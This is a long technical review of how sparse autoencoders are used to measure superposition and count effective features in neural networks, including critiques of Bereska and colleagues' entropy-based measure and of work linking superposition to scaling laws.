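*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of many models, using the image-caption datasets COCO and CC3M. Across autoencoder settings, the mean absolute cosine between latents was lower for models with more dimensions. Random directions would show the same trend, since their mean absolute cosine in m dimensions is about 0.8/√m, or 0.029 for m = 768 and 0.012 for m = 4,096. The informative quantity is each model's deviation from that curve.

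Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured overlap between two sets of autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 3,584 dimensions. The first set came from autoencoders trained on the changes in activations caused by LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tune a model. The second set was 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, a published collection of autoencoders for the unmodified model. For each latent in the first set, Prasanth K found the largest cosine with any latent in the second. These largest cosines had a mean of about 0.071 and a median of about 0.066. Prasanth K compared this with an expected value of roughly 0 for random vectors and inferred "weak but non-zero alignment".

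The study took the largest of 16,384 cosines for each adapter latent, so the value expected by chance is higher than zero, the average for a single random pair. For random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the largest cosine has a median of 0.066, equal to the measured median. The typical adapter latent is therefore no closer to the Gemma Scope dictionary than a random vector would be. Between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of latents have a match above 0.3, which helps explain why the measured mean is slightly above 0.066.

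The same study compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of about 74 degrees between them, which Prasanth K interprets as substantial separation. Two random subspaces of that size would have an average angle of about 77 degrees, so the dictionaries are, if anything, slightly better aligned than chance.

Near-random overlaps can also come from the autoencoder instead of the network. Training usually starts from random decoder directions, and latents whose directions hardly move will keep random overlaps whatever the network represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how far the directions need to move by forcing each one to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction starts that close to any particular feature is below one in 10^170. The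 constrained autoencoders still performed strongly, and Shi and colleagues report that they score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a decoder has found the network's feature directions. Prasanth K's adapter autoencoders reconstruct unseen activations much better than Gemma Scope does, but the same doubt applies to their directions.

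High overlap is ambiguous too. Two latents with a cosine of 0.9 may represent two features that interfere, or the autoencoder may have learned one feature twice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) interprets high overlap as duplication and uses decoder cosine to measure redundancy. It rejects encoder cosine for this purpose because encoder directions depend more on the need for sparse activations than on what the latents mean. However, decoder cosine cannot distinguish duplication from interference. Comparing when the latents activate helps, because two copies of a feature should respond to much the same kinds of input, though related features such as "December" and "Christmas" will also do so to some extent.

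In some models, groups of latents overlap because they cancel one another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies nine models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds a geometric cluster of such latents. It measures cancellation as the sum of the squared lengths of the latents' separate contributions, divided by the squared length of their sum. This ratio is 1 for orthogonal contributions and (100 + 81)/1 = 181 for two latents that contribute 10 and −9 along the same line. For the clusters in standard autoencoders, it ranged from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while random groups of latents of the same size gave 0.89 to 0.99. If the overlaps within such a cluster come from the autoencoder's handling of a few enormous activations, as the title suggests, it would be a mistake to count them as interference between the model's features.

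The paper also checks whether the clusters recur when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. It compares the subspaces spanned by a cluster's directions in the two runs by averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles between them. Identical subspaces score 1. Random subspaces of p and q dimensions in a space of m dimensions have an expected score of max(p, q)/m, so larger clusters tend to score higher by chance.

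| Model | Dimensions spanned by the cluster | Agreement between runs | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

GPT-2 has the highest raw agreement in the table and the least agreement beyond chance. Pythia-6.9B has the lowest raw agreement, but its score is about nine times the random value.

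### Token vectors and the scaling of loss

These cosines have been used to explain why larger language models perform better. Loss falls roughly as a power of model size, a regularity known as a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that overlap between representations is an important cause of this regularity.

Liu and colleagues start from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but make some features more frequent than others and use weight decay to control how much superposition the model learns. Strong weight decay produces weak superposition, in which the model represents roughly the m most frequent features, where m is the dimension of its hidden layer, and ignores the rest. With weak or negative weight decay (negative decay encourages longer vectors), the model represents nearly all the features with overlapping directions,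 which they call strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features the model doesn't represent, so it depends on how often those features occur. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature occurs with probability proportional to i^{−α}, where α is greater than 1. If the model represents only the first m features, adding up the probabilities of the rest gives a loss roughly proportional to m^{−(α−1)}. At α = 1.5, doubling the width, and therefore m, reduces the loss by 29 percent. If the frequencies follow another pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

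Under strong superposition, the loss comes from cross-talk between features. When features far outnumber the m dimensions, well-spread unit directions have a mean squared cosine of about 1/m. Each feature that is present therefore adds a squared error of order 1/m to the readings of the others, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this scaling in the trained toy models for a broad range of feature frequencies, although the loss fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven. This would explain why language models' scaling laws are so regular without requiring any particular distribution of features in text.

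Liu and colleagues tested the idea on the output matrices of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). The token vectors had lengths well above zero, so the models represented their whole vocabularies instead of dropping rare tokens. After the researchers rescaled the vectors to length one, the mean squared cosine between them fell roughly as 1/m across models, where m is the model's width. They then fitted the models' losses, allowing for a part that does not depend on width, and found that the rest fell as about m^{−0.91}, close to the predicted exponent of −1.

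They also found the Chinchilla scaling law consistent with their prediction. In that law, the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters N falls roughly as N^{−0.34}. N grows as m² if the number of layers stays fixed, and as m³ if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width m. The implied exponent for width is between −0.68 and −1.02, a range that includes −1 but also many other values.

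The toy-model experiments are the stronger part of the argument, since changing the weight decay changed the amount of superposition and the scaling changed with it. In the language models, the loss and the overlap both fall as width increases, but wider models usually also have more layers and may see more data, and either could reduce the loss. The 1/m scaling of the cosines is also weak evidence on its own, because random vectors have it too. A different exponent in the output matrix would have been surprising unless the vectors shared a large common component.

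Token vectors are still a sensible choice for studying the loss, because interference between them directly affects a language model's predictions. When the model moves the context vector towards one token's vector, it also raises the score of every other token whose vector has a positive cosine with that one. Measuring this interference doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

The cosines between token vectors cannot be used to determine whether more abstract features are in superposition. Suppose a model has four dimensions and represents four independent yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word is French or plural, along four orthogonal directions. A vocabulary with one token for every combination of properties has 16 vectors, (±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5). Their mean squared cosine is 0.2, the minimum for 16 directions in four dimensions, so they are in strong superposition by the token-based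 measure even though the directions for the four properties do not overlap.

The same construction works at any width. With m orthogonal properties and a token for each of the 2^m combinations, the mean squared cosine is almost exactly 1/m for large m. The scaling that Liu and colleagues found in output matrices is therefore compatible with abstract features that each have their own dimension and also with ones that are heavily superposed.

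## Counting effective features with sparse autoencoders

Bereska and colleagues estimate how many features a layer represents, which angles between directions don't show. They count each latent in a sparse autoencoder according to how much the layer uses it, because the number of latents itself is chosen by the experimenter. They then divide the total by the number of neurons to get a measure of superposition that doesn't require W or a list of features.

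### The calculation

The method has five steps.

1. Run the network on a large sample of inputs and record the layer's activation vector for each, with m entries per vector.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors and compute z_{i,s}, the activation of latent i on input s.
3. Add up each latent's activation over all inputs: A_i = Σ_s |z_{i,s}|.
4. Divide by the total to get the latent's share: p_i = A_i / Σ_j A_j.
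5. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i, and from it the number of effective features F and the features per neuron ψ:

F = e^{H(p)}, and ψ = F/m.

If k latents have equal shares, the entropy is ln k and F is k. Suppose an autoencoder finds one latent for each of the pentagon's five features, and all five occur equally often and equally strongly. Each share is 0.2, so F = 5 and ψ = 2.5, which is the number of features per dimension. If one feature instead occurs four times as often as each of the others, its share is 0.5 and the others have 0.125 each. F is then 4 and ψ is 2, although the feature directions and their overlaps haven't changed.

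F ranges from 1, when a single latent has all the activation, to the number of latents. A dictionary can contain "dead" latents, which never activate but can have long decoder directions. Bereska and colleagues therefore calculate each latent's share from its activations instead of the length of its decoder direction, which gives dead latents a share of zero. When they train their own autoencoders, they tie the encoder and decoder weights, leave out the decoder's offset, and usually multiply the sparsity penalty by λ = 0.1. For convolutional networks, which apply the same set of channels at every position in an image, they treat each position as a separate input and take m to be the number of channels.

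They interpret F as "the minimum neurons needed to encode the observed features without interference". On this interpretation, a layer with ψ = 2 simulates twice as many interference-free neurons as it has. They define superposition as compression beyond the lossless limit.

The idea extends *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), which treats a sparse autoencoder as a lossy compression algorithm and looks for accurate, concise descriptions of activations. F measures only how activation is distributed among latents, so two autoencoders with the same distribution have the same F even if one reconstructs the layer much less accurately.

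### Why eigenvalues cannot count beyond m

Older measures of dimensionality, such as the effective rank and the participation ratio, use the covariance matrix of the activations instead of an autoencoder. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the principal components. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives a set of shares, and the exponential of the shares' entropy is an effective number of dimensions.

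The effective number cannot exceed m, because the m × m covariance matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. If the pentagon's five features are independent and have equal variance, the covariance matrix is a multiple of WW^T, which is 2.5 times the identity. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so the effective number is 2, the same as for two orthogonal features with no superposition.

Bereska and colleagues also tried using the eigenvalues of a matrix recording which latents occur together to detect when several latents stand for one feature. They abandoned this approach, arguing that covariance matrices have a rank of at most m here too. That limit holds for any linear function of the activations, but a ReLU encoder isn't linear. Suppose the latents for the earlier antipodal pair, h = f_1 − f_2, are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is independently present at value 1 on 10 percent of inputs,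 the latents' covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 0.090 and 0.074. One neuron therefore gives two nonzero eigenvalues, so the rank limit doesn't rule out this approach for latents.

### How much rare features count

F belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count the species in a habitat when some are much rarer than others. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ_i p_i^q)^{1/(1−q)}.

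At q = 0, it counts every latent with a nonzero share. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit as q approaches 1 is F. At q = 2, it is 1/Σ_i p_i², the participation ratio of the shares. Higher values of q give rare latents less weight.

| Shares of activation | Order 0 | Order 1 (F) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One of 0.7, three of 0.1 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| One of 0.5, a thousand of 0.0005 | 1,001 | 63 | 4.0 |
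| One of 0.9, a hundred of 0.001 | 101 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last row could describe a layer with a hundred equally used features after it has gained one more with nine times their combined activation. The new feature reduces F from 100 to 2.2, even if the layer represents the other hundred exactly as before. This is a counterexample to Bereska and colleagues' claim that adding a feature always increases the count, which they list as an advantage of entropy.

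Bereska and colleagues also argue that entropy is the only measure with the properties they list. Claude Shannon proved a theorem of this kind in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), using three conditions: the measure is continuous, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and splitting a choice into two successive choices leaves the total unchanged when each part is weighted by how often it arises. The third condition excludes the other Hill numbers. Bereska and colleagues list only a weaker condition, that the entropies of independent sets add up. The logarithm of the order-2 Hill number also satisfies this weaker condition, is continuous, and is highest when all shares are equal.

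Shannon considered the theorem unnecessary for his theory and wrote that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications. The order determines how much a rare feature contributes to the count, and the theorem doesn't settle how much it should contribute. Order 0 suits a researcher who wants to include every feature the layer ever uses, but it also counts a latent that fires once by accident.

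### The test on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models. Each model had 20 features, 5 neurons and declining feature importances, as in the first experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. For each model, they collected 10,000 activation vectors and trained a 40-latent autoencoder on them.

They first took reference values from the toy models' own weights, where W^T W shows which features a model stores and how far they overlap. Both the entropy measure and the Frobenius ratio ‖W‖_F²/m correlated at 0.99 with these values when computed from the same weights. They then computed both measures from the autoencoders alone. The entropy measure still correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. The Frobenius ratio, however, was between 0.1 and 0.7 rather than the expected 1 to 4, and its relationship to the reference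 values was nonlinear.

They attribute this failure to the sparsity penalty, which changes the size of the autoencoder's weights. At a ratio of 0.7, the squared lengths of all 40 latents add up to 3.5, less than the total of 5 for five orthogonal unit vectors. With tied weights, this is presumably too little to reconstruct all five dimensions fully. If so, the 0.94 correlation comes from autoencoders that lost part of the activation.

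The first correlation is weak evidence, because the reference values come from the same weights as the two measures. Bereska and colleagues give no separate formula for the reference. If the shares are based on the lengths of W's columns, and those lengths are one for stored features and zero for ignored ones, then e^{H(p)} and ‖W‖_F² both equal the number of stored features. Both measures must then agree with any reference that counts stored features.

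The second correlation is a more independent test, since the autoencoder is given only activations and the reference is computed from the weights. It shows that the method can rank toy models by how many features they store. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it could be 0.94 even if every value of ψ were half the correct one. Much of the variation probably comes from sparsity, because sparser models store more features, and any other quantity that rises with sparsity would also correlate with the reference. A stricter test would compare models with the same sparsity.

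The toy-model experiment also can't show whether F is the right count when features differ greatly in frequency, as they do in a language model. This is the case in which F and the number of features differ most. Within each toy model, all 20 features are equally sparse and take values in the same range, and only their importance differs. If the stored features have directions of about the same length, their latents have roughly equal shares, and F is close to a plain count.

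When Bereska and colleagues varied the settings, the correlation was stable for most penalties between 0.001 and 10, for models with 8 to 32 features, and for dictionaries with 2 to 32 latents per neuron. It fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features, when the dictionary was too small to hold them, and when the toy models didn't train reliably. Very large dictionaries also split features, a problem the next section examines.

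A second experiment used Tracr, which compiles readable programs into transformer weights, to build one model that reverses a short sequence and another that sorts it. Bereska and colleagues compressed the models' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and measured F at each step. The reversal model starts with 45 dimensions and has about 12 effective features, so ψ is about 0.3. As the number of dimensions fell towards 12, ψ rose to about 1 and stopped there. With still fewer dimensions, F fell too, and the model eventually stopped working. The sorting model behaved the same way, with about 10 effective features.

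They suggest that the features of these programs are not sparse enough for superposition, and they take the result as indirect evidence that F measures a real limit on capacity. In a footnote they add that absolute values of F may be meaningful for such constrained tasks. This experiment is the best evidence for interpreting F as a number of neurons. However, if the features are all used regularly and have similar shares, F is close to both the number of features and the number of dimensions required, so the experiment cannot show which of the two F measures.

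### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose layers pass on vectors of 512 numbers. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream. Bereska and colleagues cut 20,000 texts from a public dataset to 512 characters each, ran them through the model, and added up the latents' activations over all tokens.

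MLP outputs had the most effective features and attention outputs the fewest, with the residual stream in between. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. The paper compares this pattern to studies of intrinsic dimension, which measure how many dimensions the activations occupy and also find a peak in early or middle layers.

The peak is at the layer labelled MLP 1, but the paper gives two values for it. According to the text, about 21,000 latents activate there at least once, and they amount to 5,600 effective features. The figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, "20×" the number of neurons, and the text repeats the factor of 20. With 512 dimensions, ψ would be 10.9 for 5,600 effective features and 19.5 for 10,000. They cannot both be right for the same measurement, so ψ for this layer is uncertain by a factor of almost two. The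 count of 21,000 is the Hill number of order 0, which would give a ratio of 41.

Even without this discrepancy, the ratio depends on what counts as a neuron. The MLP layer computes its 512 outputs from 2,048 hidden neurons, and dividing by 2,048 instead would lower the ratio from 19.5 to 4.9. The lower figure isn't ψ for the hidden neurons, since finding their shares would require a separate autoencoder, but it shows how much the choice of m matters when comparing architectures.

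Bereska and colleagues report that F levels off after 20,000 samples. This is also the number of texts they used, so if both numbers count texts, the curve flattens only where the data end. More text might add more rare latents, although these change F much less than they change the order-0 count.

### Whether F is a number of neurons

The four features in the second row of the earlier table have orthogonal directions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so F is 2.56. With the same shares in a layer of three neurons, ψ would be 0.85, which is within the lossless limit. But an exact linear readout of four independent features requires V^T W to be the 4-by-4 identity matrix, which has rank 4, and three neurons allow a rank of at most 3. An exact readout therefore needs as many dimensions for each rare feature as for the common one.

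F can also be far too high. Suppose there are a million features with values of 0 or 1, all equally common, so that F is a million. To prove their upper bound on the number of neurons needed, Garg and colleagues use random directions whose entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m. By their argument, if only one feature is present at a time, about 220 neurons are enough to keep every tied reading within 0.5 of the true value, so a threshold at 0.5 always identifies the present feature. With ten features present, about 22,000 neurons are enough. F is the same in both cases because the shares are the same.

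The minimum number of neurons depends on the readout, the permitted error, and how many features occur together, which F does not measure. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. A single neuron could encode any combination of binary features as the digits of one number if there were no noise and no limit on the decoder.

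F does not depend on the angles between the latents either. Four equally used latents give F = 4 whether their directions are orthogonal or one degree apart. In a layer of four neurons, ψ is 1 in both cases, although a small amount of noise would make the nearly parallel set unreadable. The angles do influence which latents the autoencoder finds, and it may merge very close directions, but they don't affect F once the activations are fixed.

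Features with close directions can still be easy to read, as the earlier shear example showed. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case. Each feature has its own direction c_i, nearly orthogonal to the others, and the network adds a common vector to all of them, giving w_i = c_i + 3a. The feature directions w_i then have cosine similarities of about 0.9. The readout directions v_i = c_i + 3b use a different common vector b, nearly orthogonal to a and to every c_i, so the readings have little cross-talk. Neither F nor the cosines measure how readable these features are.

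F cannot exceed the number of active latents, so if ψ is above 1, the layer has more active latents than dimensions and their directions cannot all be orthogonal. A value below 1 doesn't mean the directions are all orthogonal, as the example with four features in three neurons shows. The overlap is between latents, so it indicates superposition in the network only to the extent that the latents correspond to features.

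### The source coding theorem

Bereska and colleagues base their interpretation of F as a minimum number of neurons on Shannon's source coding theorem. They say the theorem establishes that a distribution with entropy H can be compressed without loss into e^H equally used channels. But the theorem in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* is about how many bits are needed to encode messages from a source that emits a sequence of symbols, where symbol i has probability p_i. If H is the entropy in bits, there are about 2^{HN} likely messages of N symbols, so a good code takes about HN bits to specify one, and no code can reliably use fewer.

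With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits. A message of 1,000 symbols therefore takes about 1,360 bits, compared with 2,000 for a code that uses two bits for every symbol. An alphabet of 2.56 equally likely symbols would have the same entropy. Interpreting 2.56 as a number of neurons further assumes that each symbol has its own neuron, which is a very wasteful code. If one symbol occurred at a time, 5,600 equally likely symbols would take about 12.5 bits, or 13 neurons that are either on or off.

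The shares are also not probabilities in Shannon's sense, because his symbols exclude one another, while many latents can be active on the same input. Suppose four features are independent, and each is present at value 1 on half of all inputs. Specifying which are present takes 4 bits per input. If each is present on only 1 percent of inputs, specifying this takes an average of 0.32 bits per input over a long series. Each share is 0.25 in both cases, so the entropy of the shares is 2 bits and F is 4.

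Shannon's limit also requires encoding long sequences together, but a layer must represent each input as it arrives. Entropy is still a reasonable way to summarise a set of shares, but the theorem doesn't show that F neurons are necessary or sufficient to represent the features.

### What a latent's share measures

The use of activations as shares has its own justification. Bereska and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty makes latents compete for a limited budget, so that each latent's activation reflects how much it contributes to the reconstruction. For one input, the loss is

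‖h − Σ_j z_j w_j‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|,

where w_j is here the direction of latent j. Let r_i be the part of h that the other latents leave unexplained, so r_i = h − Σ_{j≠i} z_j w_j. Bereska and colleagues state that at the optimum

|z_i| = |w_i · r_i| / λ.

This doesn't follow from the loss. For an active latent, setting the derivative with respect to z_i to zero gives −2w_i · (r_i − z_i w_i) + λ = 0, and therefore

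z_i = (w_i · r_i − λ/2) / ‖w_i‖².

The penalty should subtract a constant from the activation, but in their equation it divides the activation. Suppose w_i has length one and w_i · r_i = 2. The correct activation is 1.95 when λ = 0.1 and 1.90 when λ = 0.2, but their equation gives 20 and 10. Even the corrected formula is exact only if each activation can be optimised separately for each input. An autoencoder computes all its activations with one fixed encoder, so it can only approximate these values.

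A latent's activation is also not proportional to its contribution to the reconstruction. At the optimum, removing latent i while leaving the others unchanged increases the squared error by z_i²‖w_i‖² + λz_i. With λ = 0.1 and directions of length one, removing a latent with activation 2 increases the error by 4.2, and removing one with activation 1 increases it by 1.1. Their shares are 0.79 and 0.21 by contribution to the reconstruction, but 0.67 and 0.33 by activation. p_i is exactly latent i's share of the total penalty, since the latent adds λ|z_i| to that penalty. This supports describing p_i as a share of a budget, although the budget is part of the autoencoder rather than the network.

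The constant subtraction affects weak latents most. Suppose two latents activate on the same number of inputs, with values of 1 and 0.1 when there is no penalty. If their directions are orthogonal and have length one, λ = 0.1 reduces these values to 0.95 and 0.05. The weaker latent's share of total activation falls from 0.09 to 0.05 and F falls from 1.36 to 1.22, although the network has not changed. Reducing every activation by the same percentage would leave F unchanged. Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyse feature recovery mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* and find that standard autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features, shrinking some and losing others altogether.

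### How far ψ is independent of scale

Unlike the Frobenius ratio, F doesn't depend on scale once the latents are fixed, because doubling every latent's activation leaves the shares unchanged. But if the network's own activations double, the experimenter has to train a new autoencoder, which may divide the activation differently.

Suppose every activation vector is multiplied by c while λ stays the same. An autoencoder can keep its weights and multiply its offsets by c, so that each latent becomes cz_i. Its loss is then

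c²‖h − Σ_j z_j w_j‖² + cλ Σ_j |z_j| = c²(‖h − Σ_j z_j w_j‖² + (λ/c) Σ_j |z_j|).

The factor c² in front doesn't affect which solution is best, so training on the larger activations is equivalent to training on the original ones with a penalty of λ/c. If the activations become ten times larger, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.01 on the original activations. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments on a small network, a penalty of 0.01 was weak enough for the count to keep rising as they enlarged the dictionary. With a fixed penalty, ψ can therefore change when the scale of the activations changes. Multiplying λ by c, or rescaling the activations to a standard size before training, removes this dependence.

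Another ambiguity arises when the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Multiplying one latent's activation by 9 and dividing its decoder direction by 9 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If that latent and one other had equal shares, their shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and F falls from 2 to 1.38. The penalty doesn't give the decoder directions sensible lengths either, because shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate always lowers it.

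Tying the weights prevents this, since rescaling a tied direction also changes the reconstruction. With untied weights, fixing every decoder direction at length one also prevents it. For an autoencoder with neither constraint, replacing z_i with z_i‖w_i‖ would make the shares independent of the rescaling, because the two factors of 9 cancel.

### Comparing networks

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the effective size of the alphabet a layer uses for its internal communication, and they advise against treating it as a literal count. They note that the autoencoder can distort F by splitting or merging features, missing some, or adding latents that play no role in the network. Their calculation also assumes that latents contribute independent information, which correlated features don't.

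They defend the measure as a way to compare networks. They expect many of the errors to affect two networks in the same way if both go through the same procedure, with the same number of latents per neuron and the same penalty. The difference between the two values would then be informative even though the values themselves may be wrong. The toy-model results support this to some extent, since a correlation of 0.94 means the method mostly ranked the models correctly.

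The same settings can still affect two networks differently, however. If one network's activations are three times larger than the other's, a shared penalty of 0.1 acts on it like a penalty of 0.033. A change in training, such as adding dropout or adversarial examples, could therefore change F by changing the size of the activations, even if the number of features stays the same. Such comparisons are more convincing if the researchers bring the activations to the same scale and report the reconstruction error along with F, because an autoencoder that fails to reconstruct part of one network's activations may have missed some of its features.

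A difference in F can also arise in two ways. If F is 100 for one network and 50 for another, the second may use half as many latents, or it may use the same latents less evenly. Reporting the order-0 count as well would help distinguish these cases, provided that a threshold excludes latents that rarely activate.

Absolute counts may still be possible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that every activation vector is an exact combination of a few features from a fixed dictionary, and that the inputs are varied enough. It proves that such a dictionary is rigid. In the paper's analogy to words, any dictionary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. Under these assumptions, the number of features would be a property of the representation and not of the analyst's choices. But it would correspond to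 the Hill number of order 0, since every feature counts equally, no matter how rarely it occurs.

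## How the choice of sparse autoencoder changes the result

Every measure based on a sparse autoencoder treats the autoencoder's latents as features. Different autoencoders trained on the same layer can therefore give different overlaps and different values of F, the number of effective features. Errors in the latents can make the layer look more or less crowded than it is.

### Splitting

Suppose a layer has four equally used features with orthogonal directions, so F is 4 and every cosine is zero. An autoencoder finds three of them correctly but splits the fourth into two latents with the same direction, each active on half of the inputs where the feature is present. The three correct latents then each have a 0.25 share of activation and the two split latents each have 0.125, so F rises to 4.76. The mean maximum cosine rises from 0 to 0.4, because two of the five latents have an exact duplicate.

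Splitting a latent that has a share p of all activation into k equal parts multiplies F by k^p. With ten parts, F is multiplied by 3.2 if the latent has half of all activation, but by only 1.002 if it has a thousandth. The mean maximum cosine gives every latent the same weight, so splitting a rare feature changes the mean as much as splitting a common one.

The training objective can favour splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. If the 1,000 latents shared the activation evenly, F would be 1,000 for data with two features. However, two is the right count only if the spread within the clusters is noise. That spread fills all 100 dimensions, and the extra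 latents presumably lower the loss by fitting it.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that latents which always activate together probably come from one feature. That test would catch some split features but not the one in the example above, because its two latents never activate together. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, where at least ten latents shared a single yes-or-no property and mostly activated on different prompts.

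### Absorption

Absorption occurs when the latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs that contain the feature, because a more specific latent represents that feature instead. Suppose the general feature is "starts with S" and the specific one is the word "short", with orthogonal directions w_1 and w_2. The general feature is present on 20 percent of inputs and the specific one on half of those, both with value 1. A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, and F is 1.89.

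An absorbing dictionary replaces the direction w_2 with (w_1 + w_2)/√2. On the word "short", this latent alone reconstructs both features, with an activation of 1.41. The general latent's activation is the dot product of the input with w_1 − w_2, which is 0 on "short" and 1 on other words starting with S. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average sum of activations falls from 0.30 to 0.24, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. The cosine between the two latents' decoder directions is 0.71, although the feature directions w_1 and w_2 are orthogonal.

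F rises slightly, to 1.97. But if the specific feature is present on 90 percent of the inputs that contain the general feature, absorption lowers F from 2.00 to 1.30, because the general latent hardly ever activates. Absorption can raise or lower F, but in this example it always adds overlap.

Chanin and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found a real case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and removing a latent specific to that word sharply reduced the model's score for the correct letter. The cosine between the specific latent and a probe for the letter was 0.12, much lower than in the example but about six times the typical value for random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Across dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the number of latents and the sparsity, but the tests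 covered only first letters.

Bereska and colleagues note that tying the encoder to the decoder can prevent absorption. It would do so here, because the general latent would have to read along w_1 and would therefore respond to "short".

### Mixing correlated features

A dictionary with too few latents tends to merge features that occur together. For example, suppose a layer has four equally common features. Two of them have a cosine of 0.5 and almost always occur together, and all other pairs are orthogonal. If one latent represents both correlated features, F falls from 4 to about 2.9 and the mean squared cosine falls from 0.042 to 0, even though the two features still overlap in the layer.

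With partial mixing, the autoencoder keeps a latent for each of two orthogonal features, but each latent's direction also includes half of the other feature's direction, like the averaging probes described earlier. The cosine between the latents is then 0.8 instead of 0, but F stays at 2 if they are equally active.

The result also depends on how many latents are allowed to be active on each input. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that allowing too few encourages latents that mix correlated features, and that many commonly used autoencoders allow too few. They also point out that a merged latent may be accurate, because the network itself may have merged the features, as the toy model did with correlated pairs when it lacked the room to represent them separately.

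### Different random seeds

Autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different latents. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. In each dictionary, the two latents have a cosine of 0 with each other, and F = 2 if they are equally active. The summary measures are the same for both runs, but each latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its closest match in the other run, so a claim about a particular latent from one run would not apply to the other.

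Runs can also differ in which features they split. One run on the earlier layer might give F = 4 and a mean maximum cosine of 0, while another gives 4.76 and 0.4.

According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2 and found that 94 percent of the latents in one had a partner in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient, since the rotated pair above would score 100 percent. In another study covered by the survey, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, while the unstable ones have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. If this is typical, F should vary less between seeds than measures that weight every latent equally.

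### The part left unreconstructed

A sparse autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error and still miss all of a layer's superposition. Suppose a layer has four dimensions and eight independent features. Four common features, each present on 1 percent of inputs, have orthogonal directions. Four rare features, each present on 0.1 percent, each point opposite to a different common feature. An autoencoder that finds only the common features explains 91 percent of the variance in the activations. It gives a mean maximum cosine of 0, when the value for all eight features is 1, and an F of 4 instead of 5.4. The number of effective features per neuron is therefore 1 instead of 1.36, so the layer appears to have no superposition.

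Larger dictionaries reduce this problem but may not remove it. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fit by Engels and colleagues in which a dictionary of n latents leaves a share of 0.186 + 2.708n^{−0.317} of the variance unexplained. Under this fit, going from 16,384 latents to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31 to 22 percent. The share never falls below 0.186, but that floor is an extrapolation and has not been proven. Some of the unexplained variance may also be dense structure that no sparse dictionary would capture, so it should not all be counted as missing features.

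### Whether the count levels off in larger dictionaries

If larger dictionaries kept splitting features, F would have no natural value. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether this happens in networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on multi-task sparse parity. In this task, part of the input selects one of three problems, and the network must output whether the number of ones among that problem's four bits is odd or even.

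They trained autoencoders with between 32 and 1,024 latents and penalties from 0.01 to 10. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the number of latents grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

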